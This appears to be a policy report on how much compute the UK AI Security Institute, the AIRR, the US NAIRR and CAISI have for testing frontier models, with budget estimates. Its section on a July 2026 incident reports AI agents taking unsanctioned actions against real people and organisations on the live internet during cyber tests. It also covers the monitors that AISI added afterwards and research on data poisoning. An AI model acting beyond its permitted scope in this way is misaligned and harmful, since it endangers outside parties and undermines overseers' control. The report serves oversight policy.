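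The guarantee did not specify a number of chips or GPU-hours. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, said at the time that the new allocation model, including AISI's part in it, needed more detail. More than a year later, the government does not appear to have said how much computing time AISI has received. A hypothetical share of 0.1% of Isambard-AI, or five chips, would satisfy the wording of the guarantee, as would a share of 5%, or 272 chips. The larger share would give AISI almost 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, which is more than any project could win in the 2026 science call and enough for a serious research programme on small models.

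Responsibilities within government have also changed since 2025, when the department for science and technology oversaw both AISI and AIRR. AISI has moved to the Cabinet Office, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now helps run the AIRR competitions. Narayan, the AI minister, works in both departments, according to the address on *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to him from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He may be able to settle disputes between them, but AISI's access to compute now depends partly on a department whose main aim is economic growth.

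AISI's funding is easier to trace, but the published figures are not annual. Out-Law News, a legal news service, reports that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million for AISI. Her successor, John Healey, added £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Together, these sums would give AISI £120 million a year if both were spent over the same three years, or £90 million a year if spent over four. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

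The government does not appear to publish what AISI spends on compute, but the earlier cost estimates suggest what it could afford. AISI had tested more than 30 models in about two years by December 2025, or roughly 15 a year. If each test used week-long tasks at the high estimate of $426,000, and AISI ran it both with and without the model's safeguards, testing 15 models would cost about $12.8 million a year, roughly a tenth of the lower budget figure. AISI could pay for this, though it would have to repeat the tests in several subjects, and staff and security would take up much of the remaining budget.

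### What AISI can run on a public machine

On a public supercomputer, AISI can test, examine and fine-tune any model whose weights it holds, and it can train small models from scratch.

Several projects on AISI's blog require model weights or training runs, so they could make good use of AIRR, whether or not AISI ran them there. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it. A year earlier, AISI had worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to study how an attacker might corrupt a model by planting text in its training data. AISI also researches ways to catch misbehaviour by monitoring a model's internal signals.

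Testing a closed model as an agent requires the tester to provide computers separate from the servers that run the model. These host the test environment, which includes the virtual machine where the agent runs commands, any simulated network it has to attack, and the software that records and scores the attempt. The environment mostly needs ordinary processors, memory and well-designed network controls, so thousands of AI chips would add little.

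AISI says only that it runs its cyber tests in its own "research environment". In July 2026 it described using frontier models to search its research platform for cloud misconfigurations, which suggests at least part of the platform runs in the cloud. Neither AISI nor the University of Bristol appears to have said that closed models are tested on Isambard-AI. The models themselves could run there only if their developers agreed to install the weights.

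Developers give AISI this access voluntarily, and the arrangement was unstable in 2026. In June a minister told the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) debate that AISI was one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. By September AISI had lost early access to the newest Mythos model. The US government changed its policy in October to allow British testing before release. According to NDTV Profit, the change followed lobbying by Narayan, who partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III.

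AISI does not seem to want legal powers over developers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements for them. AISI has said that developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous and reproducible. This may well be true, and a cooperative institute may learn things that a regulator would not. But in September the White House was the obstacle to AISI's access, and the quality of its tests did not protect that access.

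Developers are also starting to fund British work on AI risks. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside £165 million from the government. Credits pay for inference on the developers' own services, so the companies may be able to limit how the initiative uses them. That matters little if scientists use the models to detect outbreaks, but it matters more if the initiative also tests whether the models could help someone cause one, because the companies would then be partly funding tests of their own models.

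### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI had access to models and the means to test them, but a security failure forced it to stop its most dangerous tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, across ten of those attempts, in which agents targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. It found no evidence that these actions had caused real-world harm.

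Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These figures don't show how often either model would behave this way in normal use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to find out the most that the models could do. Some tasks were also misconfigured and appeared to the agents to have no legitimate solution, although some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

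In July the agents used the internet connection that AISI had given them. They did not break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems. AISI had already studied the danger of sandbox escapes and published a benchmark for them in March. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of giving agents internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

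The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every attempt and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI later told the affected parties and planned an independent review by METR. AISI says that in several cases an agent failed only because people outside AISI were vigilant.

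AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by AISI on 1 October, says the institute could now resume most of its evaluation work. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, had supported the repairs. AISI continued some testing during the interruption, which lasted about two months. It examined GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September and published results from simulated attacks later that month.

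AISI made three changes before resuming the riskiest tests. One was to tighten control of internet access, which staff must now justify for each test. This makes an accident less likely, but like a low token cap, it could also make a model look weaker than it is, since a real attacker would have full internet access.

AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. If 122 attempts used 50 million tokens each, as AISI's longer cyber tasks allow, they would produce about six billion tokens of activity to check. People could not read all that in time to intervene, so some of the monitoring has to be automatic. If another AI model does the checking, it will also need compute, which the earlier cost estimates leave out.

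Finally, AISI changed how it designs tests and their environments. It now wants staff to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to limit the possible damage in advance. It also promised more checks that each task has a solution the agent is allowed to use.

These precautions affect how AISI could use its share of AIRR. University scientists and start-ups also use Isambard-AI, so AISI could not responsibly run an agent trained to attack computers there without strong isolation. Guaranteed GPU-hours would be of little use for such tests unless AISI also had a secure part of the machine, control over its network connections and staff who could shut down a test at any hour.

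The government has begun to plan for similar incidents elsewhere. The October Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond when AI agents go out of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that ministers also intend to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. A reporting duty that applied only to companies would not have covered the July incident, which happened inside a government institute.

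## The United States: the National AI Research Resource

The nearest American equivalent to AIRR is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives university researchers and teachers free computing time, data and access to models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs NAIRR and is the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own and passes on time that federal agencies and companies contribute. Unlike AIRR, which reserves time for AISI, NAIRR doesn't appear to reserve any for CAISI, the federal testing centre.

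### From a task force to an operations centre

In a 2020 law, Congress told NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force to study whether a national AI research resource was feasible. According to NSF, the law required the task force to have equal numbers of experts from government, universities and private organisations. Members included Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI is part of, and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud.

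In its final report, published in January 2023, the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, mostly for computing and other resources. It also suggested starting with a pilot, as Bates recounts in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI gave NSF 90 days to launch one, and the pilot opened in January 2024.

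The pilot supported 35 projects in its first round in May 2024, and NSF put the total at over 800 by September 2026. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF kept it running, and on 1 September announced an operations centre that would turn it into a lasting programme.

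The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new centre, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The two institutions will use it to coordinate the organisations that contribute resources, build a single website where researchers can find and request those resources, train and support users, and gradually take over running the pilot.

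The award therefore pays for coordination, and the chips have to come from elsewhere. It averages $7 million a year. If the centre spent all of that on renting chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, it could keep about 400 running all year, compared with the 5,448 in Isambard-AI. The award is also small for coordination alone, since the task force had wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for the body that would operate NAIRR. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reported that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year on the centre, five times what it eventually awarded.

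### Who pays for the computers

NSF buys supercomputers through other budgets. TACC is building the next large one, Horizon, as part of a national computing facility. Bates reports that Horizon should have 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera, NSF's largest system when the pilot began. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF asked for $81.45 million to continue building the facility. NAIRR users will be able to use it but will share it with scientists in every other field.

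NAIRR's own funding is harder to establish. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the money, welcomed a 2026 spending bill passed by the House of Representatives. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, puts NAIRR's share of that bill at $30 million, about 7% of the yearly average that the task force had proposed. For 2027, NSF says in its chapter on AI that it will support moving NAIRR beyond the pilot, but gives no amount. NSF plans to cut its total spending on AI by about a third, from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million in 2027.

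NSF would struggle to fund the task force's plan from a budget of that size. The proposed average of $433 million a year equals 66% of NSF's total AI request for 2027. It also exceeds the $249 million that the NSF office in charge of NAIRR spent on all its programmes in 2025 (NSF, 2026).

Some states are building public computing facilities for AI. New York is well ahead with Empire AI, a computing centre at the University at Buffalo that the state's main research universities share. By 2025, the state and its partners had committed more than $500 million to it, far more than NSF has given the national operations centre. California's 2025 law on frontier AI includes a plan for a public cluster called CalCompute. The law calls for a design by January 2027, but that part takes effect only once the legislature funds it. NSF is encouraging other states to follow. *NSF Launches $100M Program to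 Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a new programme of state and regional hubs, which the operations centre will help connect to NAIRR. Like NAIRR, these projects mainly serve universities, and neither New York nor California has created a testing body like AISI to use these facilities.

### How researchers get time

The federal contribution began with a small group of machines. TACC (2024) listed its own Frontera and Lonestar6, others in Pittsburgh and Illinois, and two Department of Energy resources. NSF later added more of its university machines.

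Companies and non-profits contribute chips, cloud credits, software and access to models. The table gives some of the larger commitments from the pilot, and those most relevant to testing, as NSF lists them.

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, and access to models, including OpenAI's |
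| Voltage Park, a cloud company | 1 million GPU-hours |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |
| Meta | Collaboration with researchers studying its Llama models |

These commitments are hard to add up because the amount of computing a dollar of cloud credit buys depends on the price, and the public machines use several kinds of chip. NSF does not appear to publish a total for NAIRR in GPU-hours or any other unit.

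NSF says the Voltage Park donation consists of time on Nvidia H100s, which are of the same generation as the chips in Isambard-AI. The million GPU-hours donated would keep 114 H100s busy for a year, or cover about a quarter of the training run in the earlier example. By comparison, a single project could request 1.4 million GPU-hours in the UK's 2026 science call.

Researchers apply for time on a particular resource. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article on a grant-writing site, describes a three-page request and a monthly review. A start-up project, which lets a team test its software and estimate how much time it needs, lasts about three months, and a full research project lasts about a year. Monthly review is quicker than the British science competitions, which open only occasionally, but a team may still wait weeks after an important model release for its first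 GPU-hour.

NSF doesn't appear to publish a typical allocation either. Bates gives the example of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry and received 5,000 hours on Lonestar to train models of how proteins interact. If each hour is one chip for one hour, the allocation would run a single chip for about seven months. It would be several times larger if an hour covers a whole server. By comparison, the smallest project in the UK's 2026 call could have 50,000 GPU-hours.

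A small allocation is enough for some kinds of testing. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 5,000 GPU-hours would be enough to run the hypothetical billion-token test about 35 times, or perhaps ten times in practice because chips sit idle some of the time. The same hours would provide only about a thousandth of the compute needed for the training run, and Lonestar's older chips would provide less compute for both. A university team with an allocation like Baker's could test an open-weight model thoroughly or fine-tune a small one, but it could not train a model close to the frontier.

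### Research on safety and evaluation

NAIRR initially put more emphasis on safety than AIRR's science competitions have. In a bulletin on the first call for proposals, NSF said it was looking mainly for research on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and secondarily for proposals on health care, the environment and education.

Only some of the pilot's first-round projects concerned AI safety. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions work on the safety and security of language models, on privacy and on detecting deepfakes, but the round also supported projects on permafrost, aquatic science and agricultural pests. "Trustworthy AI" is also a broad label. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* includes trustworthy AI for science among the aims of its three first-round projects.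 Knowing whether a physicist can rely on a model's predictions is useful, but it has little bearing on whether a chatbot could help someone attack a power grid.

Doctoral students at the University of Utah ran a project closer to what a government tester needs. They used DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois, to test the accuracy, reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of compressed language models. To compress a model, an engineer might store each weight with fewer digits or remove the weights that seem to matter least. The compressed model runs on cheaper hardware but may behave differently. Suppose a laboratory finds that an open-weight model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. If compression has undone some of the training behind those refusals, the compressed copy that most people download may refuse far fewer, and the laboratory's result would be wrong for the version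 in use.

This work needs model weights and a modest amount of inference, so it suits a public machine well. NCSA, the Illinois centre that runs DeltaAI, also presents it as an example of what the pilot has achieved. Neither NCSA nor Bates reports the size of the students' allocation or their findings. NSF's public accounts describe most of NAIRR's other safety work by topic and likewise omit how much computing time it received and what it found.

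The government's priorities have also changed since 2024. NAIRR's four goals still include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust", and NSF's 2027 budget request lists interpretability, control and robustness among the topics it will fund. But the operations centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, told Bruch that the centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A proposal to study deception in models may now have to compete with proposals for fusion and drug discovery research, as it would in Britain.

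Free computing time is also of little use to a team that has lost the funding for its salaries. Government Executive reports that NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of the cancelled grants funded work on detecting deepfakes, a subject NAIRR had supported with computing time less than a year earlier.

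### How far NAIRR helps with oversight

NAIRR's users choose their own questions, so CAISI can't send it a model and ask for an answer in ten days. A professor might be interested in the same model, but would have to apply for computing time, wait for the review and do the work alongside teaching. The UK can pause projects on AIRR for "urgent national requirements", but NAIRR does not appear to have an equivalent power. Creating one would be difficult because NAIRR's resources belong to many organisations, each with its own rules.

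Some of those organisations also develop the models that most need independent study. The clearest case is OpenAI, whose credits are meant for research on safety and evaluation. At the costs estimated earlier, $1 million would pay for about 280 runs of AISI's present cyber tests, but only two of the hypothetical tests with week-long tasks. A team that uses the credits sends its prompts to OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI decides which models to offer and whether to renew the credits. Anthropic's contribution is narrower. Climate scientists can use Claude in their work, but the offer doesn't extend to researchers who study Claude itself.

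This conflict of interest affects only part of NAIRR. A team that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on DeltaAI doesn't need the developer's help or goodwill. Chips from Voltage Park are also less of a concern than credits from OpenAI, because Voltage Park rents out computers for a living and has less to lose from a bad test result.

NAIRR doesn't give anyone a right to the weights of a closed model, and Horizon's extra chips won't change that. OpenAI and Anthropic offer access to their models through their own services, so a researcher who wants to examine a model's internals has to use an open one.

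Supporters of NAIRR can reply that governments can't test models without trained people and good methods, and that universities produce both. NSF says the pilot has supported 6,000 students, some of whom could go on to work for CAISI or AISI. A university team might also find a way to detect hidden abilities by studying an open-weight model's activations, and CAISI could then ask a developer for enough access to try the method on a closed model. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already advises NAIRR on testing and evaluation, so it could hear about such work early. IBM has contributed benchmarks on safety and trust, which students can practise on and improve.

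I find the argument about people fairly convincing, although most of the 6,000 students were probably learning to use AI rather than to test it. The argument about methods is plausible but has less evidence. NSF counts projects, students and partners, but it doesn't appear to track how many of NAIRR's methods testing bodies have adopted, or how many of its users have gone on to work for one.

University researchers can also publish their findings, an advantage that matters more now than it did in 2024 because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. A university team that finds a serious flaw in an open-weight model can post the result the same day without any official's approval, though it may worry about its next NSF grant.

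### A permanent place in law

The award for NAIRR's operations centre lasts five years, and Congress decides NSF's budget every year, although Granted's headline calls NAIRR permanent. Members of Congress have been trying to write NAIRR into law since 2023, when they introduced the CREATE AI Act.

A more recent Senate bill, S. 4441, would establish NAIRR within NSF and require it to be running within a year of enactment. The bill does not appear to have passed. According to a summary on the legislation-tracking website Congress Docket, it would create a programme office to manage the budget and report publicly each year on progress and available resources. These reports might finally show how much computing time NAIRR has and who uses it.

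The bill would also open NAIRR to federal bodies, alongside universities, non-profits and some small businesses. CAISI's staff could then apply, like other users, for time to study open-weight models. Agencies, states and private organisations would still choose whether to contribute resources, so a developer could continue to give climate scientists access to its model without giving CAISI access.

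## The United States: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Five leading American developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. But CAISI has a small budget and no legal right to access any model, and in June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its results.

### Access to five developers' models

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center has renegotiated its previous partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy for keeping America ahead in AI. The agreements let CAISI test models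 before and after release and do research with the developers.

By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total is hard to interpret because one evaluation could be an afternoon of automated questions or a month of expert work. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March list four kinds of evaluation. Automated tests measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and national security tests look for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities. CAISI also makes quick assessments of new Chinese models and tests how well agents withstand new kinds of attack. If AISI's results are a guide, the cyber tests need by far the most tokens.

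Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none, so that CAISI can test abilities that a released model's refusals would hide. Outsiders can't normally get such a version of a closed model, however much compute they have.

Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. A chemical weapons specialist, for example, could tell whether a model's answer contains a dangerous detail or a mistake that would make the recipe fail. CAISI's own staff might not be able to tell, and an automated grader would be even less reliable.

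Neither the federal government nor the companies have to act on CAISI's findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how little influence CAISI had when its parent agency, the Commerce Department, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, but a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders decided the outcome.

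Transformer also points out that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have tested those models less thoroughly, or it may have shared its findings privately, but the published reports don't show which.

### Whose computers run the tests

NIST's announcement doesn't mention whose computers run the models or who pays for the tokens. CAISI may well use the developers' own servers, as outside testers usually do. If the developers also donate the tokens, CAISI can do much more testing with its money, but the developers then control how many tokens it can use.

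This arrangement is much less suitable for classified tests, because CAISI can't send secret questions to servers whose operators lack security clearance. The agreements allow for testing in classified environments, which would normally mean installing the model in a secure data centre, which could be run by the developer, a cloud company with cleared staff or the government. CAISI couldn't rent extra chips from the ordinary cloud for such a test, so the secure site's capacity would limit how many attempts could run at once.

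New methods might ease this problem. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might eventually let a developer's server process a question that the developer can't read. Some of them, such as computing on encrypted data, require much more computation, so CAISI might need extra compute to keep its questions secret.

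### The budget and Congress

Congress allotted CAISI "up to" $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The loan is temporary, so CAISI can't rely on it to pay for staff or testing in later years.

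The administration requested $27 million for 2027, an increase of $16 million. NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models, and the other $5 million on research and publishing evaluations. The increase would pay for 34 new posts, including two for senior specialists in offensive hacking.

Pay and benefits would take about $5.1 million of the increase. The request has no separate line for compute, but several lines could include some. The most likely are equipment ($1.8 million), services from outside the government ($2.1 million), and communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges ($1.9 million). Together they total $5.9 million, but they also have to cover ordinary running costs, so CAISI would probably have much less than that for chips and tokens.

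Congress has made limited progress on the request. The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 spending bill for Commerce and related agencies 32 to 28 in May, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). A June presentation by NIST (2026) shows that the bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested, but the presentation has no separate figure for CAISI. In November, AP still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year.

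A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would establish CAISI in law, so that a future administration could not abolish it without Congress. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and the authorised amount is $7 million below the administration's request.

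The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed to do its job. According to Transformer, he also withdrew it because a House rule stops committees from raising the amount above a ceiling set by the appropriators, currently $20 million. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a House hearing that CAISI could benefit from more resources.

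An amendment listed by the House Science Committee would also give CAISI the task of assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Testing that ability takes chips as well as tokens, as MLE-Bench does, and an agent with a more ambitious research project could use far more than that test's 1,800 GPU-hours.

The bill would give CAISI a more secure position but little new power. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a broader discussion draft, would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private auditors, according to Transformer. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats oppose overriding them, and Transformer thinks the draft has almost no chance of passing in this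 Congress.

### What a fully funded center would cost

The Institute for Progress estimated the resources CAISI would need to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. A limited version of the center would cost $26 million a year, close to the administration's request for 2027. It could run the main tests on new American and foreign models, but would have little capacity to work with industry, foreign governments or the intelligence agencies.

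The full version would cost $84 million. The largest item is $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, followed by $13.7 million to run tests and track progress in AI. CAISI would spend $10.2 million on sharing results and working with industry and foreign standards bodies, and $3.5 million on bringing AI experts into government. The remaining $32 million would cover support staff, overheads, outside contractors and compute.

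The think tank notes that $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. It also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of total government spending. The $850 million figure is useful for lobbying but is a poor guide to CAISI's needs, because the US government's budget is much larger than Britain's while testing a frontier model costs about the same in both countries.

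The think tank's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200 a year for each member of staff, or about $350,000 with benefits and other running costs. It then adds 10% for other overheads. Contracting comes to 10% of the resulting total, and compute to 8%. In its 2027 request, NIST offers most of the new scientists salaries between about $144,000 and $169,000, so the think tank's figure may be a more realistic estimate of what it takes to compete with AI companies.

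If B is the cost of staff and overheads, then

B + 0.10B + 0.08B = $84 million,

so B is about $71.2 million and compute about $5.7 million. The same calculation gives the limited version about $1.8 million for compute.

At the assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, $5.7 million would buy about 2.85 million GPU-hours, enough to run 325 chips all year. CAISI could study open-weight models and train small ones on that budget. It couldn't complete the training run in the earlier example, which takes about four million GPU-hours, even if it spent the whole budget on it.

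The next table applies the same ratio to the other budgets under discussion. The last column assumes that CAISI spends all its compute money on running the hypothetical suite of week-long tasks, at the high estimate of $426,000 per run.

| Budget | Total per year | Implied compute | Runs of week-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026, including the loan | $15 million | $1.0 million | 2 |
| House bill | $20 million | $1.4 million | 3 |
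| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | $1.8 million | 4 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | $1.8 million | 4 |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | $5.7 million | 13 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | $6.8 million | 15 |

### Whether compute should follow salaries

Budgeting for compute as a share of salaries is simple, and some of the cost depends on staff. More evaluators can build and run more tests, and someone has to read the results. The Institute for Progress points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or the question was faulty. Longer attempts therefore increase both staff work and token costs.

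But the cost of inference depends mainly on how much testing CAISI does:

annual cost = models × versions × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token.

Suppose CAISI tests 20 models a year, each with and without safeguards, with 355 attempts per version. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, the bill is

20 × 2 × 355 × $10 = $142,000.

If an attempt at a week-long task costs $1,200, the same programme costs about $17 million, three times the $5.7 million for compute in the full budget. The first bill is less than 3% of that $5.7 million. CAISI could have the same number of staff in both cases, since it would be testing the same models the same number of times. To cover the larger bill, compute would have to rise from 8% of staff costs and overheads to about 24%.

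The Institute for Progress also expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, so staff can move from building tests to running them. The questions may well last that long if they stay secret. But AISI's work suggests that newer models can make use of more tokens on the same hacking tasks, so even an unchanged test may cost more to run each year. NIST's request raises the 2027 target for published reports from four to eight but does not specify how many tokens each test should use, so CAISI could meet the target with short tests that reveal little about what the models can do.

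Falling token prices would help, and if developers pay for the inference, 8% may be more than enough. But CAISI would depend less on developers if Congress funded its compute separately, based the amount on the number and length of the tests CAISI plans to run, and reviewed it each year. CAISI could then ask for more tokens without justifying more staff.

The Institute for Progress suggests other sources of money, including NIST's laboratory budget. That would be difficult in 2027, because the administration wants to cut laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to NIST's June presentation. The think tank also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, which could accept money from industry and philanthropists, but would still want Congress to pay for CAISI's core work. That matters because a foundation that paid for tests with developers' money would bring back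 the conflict of interest that public funding is meant to avoid.

### What the Department of Energy could add

The Department of Energy runs national laboratories with some of the country's largest supercomputers, as well as secure networks and specialists in nuclear weapons. For classified tests, these laboratories could give CAISI the chips and experts it lacks. The Institute for Progress expects the department to help develop tests on nuclear, chemical and biological threats, so CAISI would have to hire fewer specialists.

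In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its closed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists to use. A developer that agrees to this for research could also agree to it for testing, although it might object to testers examining or altering the weights.

The department also runs the Genesis Mission, which brings together the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Some of this equipment could host model tests, but it isn't clear that the department has reserved any computing time for them. Because the programme is meant for scientific discovery, CAISI would probably have to compete with physicists and drug researchers. As with AISI's guarantee from the British government, a promise of access would be worth little without a stated number of GPU-hours.

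Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, which also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Moving it there would bring its testers closer to the supercomputers. But the move could disrupt their work for months, and CAISI could get most of the same benefit without moving, through an agreement for a fixed amount of computing time. The bill the committee approved calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST while keeping it within the Commerce Department.

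### Executive Order 14409 and the turn to secrecy

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second system for testing frontier models, limited to their hacking abilities. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the order directs the treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to jointly develop classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

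The order mainly affects access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participating developers make covered models available to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary. Thirty days is slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and more than four times as long as AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a developer could offer less.

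The extra time is useful only if the agencies have enough compute for the tests. An attempt at a week-long task could take 80 hours, so 355 attempts, run 40 at a time, would take nine rounds, or exactly 30 days. A secure site that could run only 20 at a time would need 60 days. Testers there would have to stop halfway through, make fewer attempts or choose shorter tasks.

The order also gives a role in testing to CISA, which helps protect the country's power grids and other vital systems. CISA had been slow to get access to new models, and the Institute for Progress reports that it still didn't have Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the model's release. CAISI's position is less clear. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, but Transformer says CAISI is expected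 to play a "crucial" role in the new testing standards.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order (Amrith Ramkumar, cited in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Gizmodo's summary of the article names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and sharing results within the government.

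The Journal linked the decision to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears justify withholding some details. A report that describes exactly how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and test questions lose their value once published. But CAISI could publish a model's overall score, its token budget and the number of attempts without revealing attack methods or test questions. Without such reports, other governments and researchers can't judge how thorough CAISI's tests are.

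Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the administration to let CAISI publish again where possible. He argued in his letter that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's published work warned American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The pause also conflicts with the administration's budget request, which includes money for publishing evaluations and lists the number of published reports as a measure of success.

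The White House completed a voluntary testing framework on 3 August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that it covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Officials did not release the document, its measures or the date when companies would start to follow it, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still secret in September.

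The public therefore can't tell whether the framework gives testers a minimum token budget, requires the developer to pay for inference, or lets the government keep using a model after release. Publishing these terms would reveal little to an attacker. It would also let smaller developers learn what the government expects before they have a model that qualifies.

NIST has announced a new evaluation platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The platform could give the government better tests if developers haven't seen the data, but it won't reduce the inference compute needed to run them.

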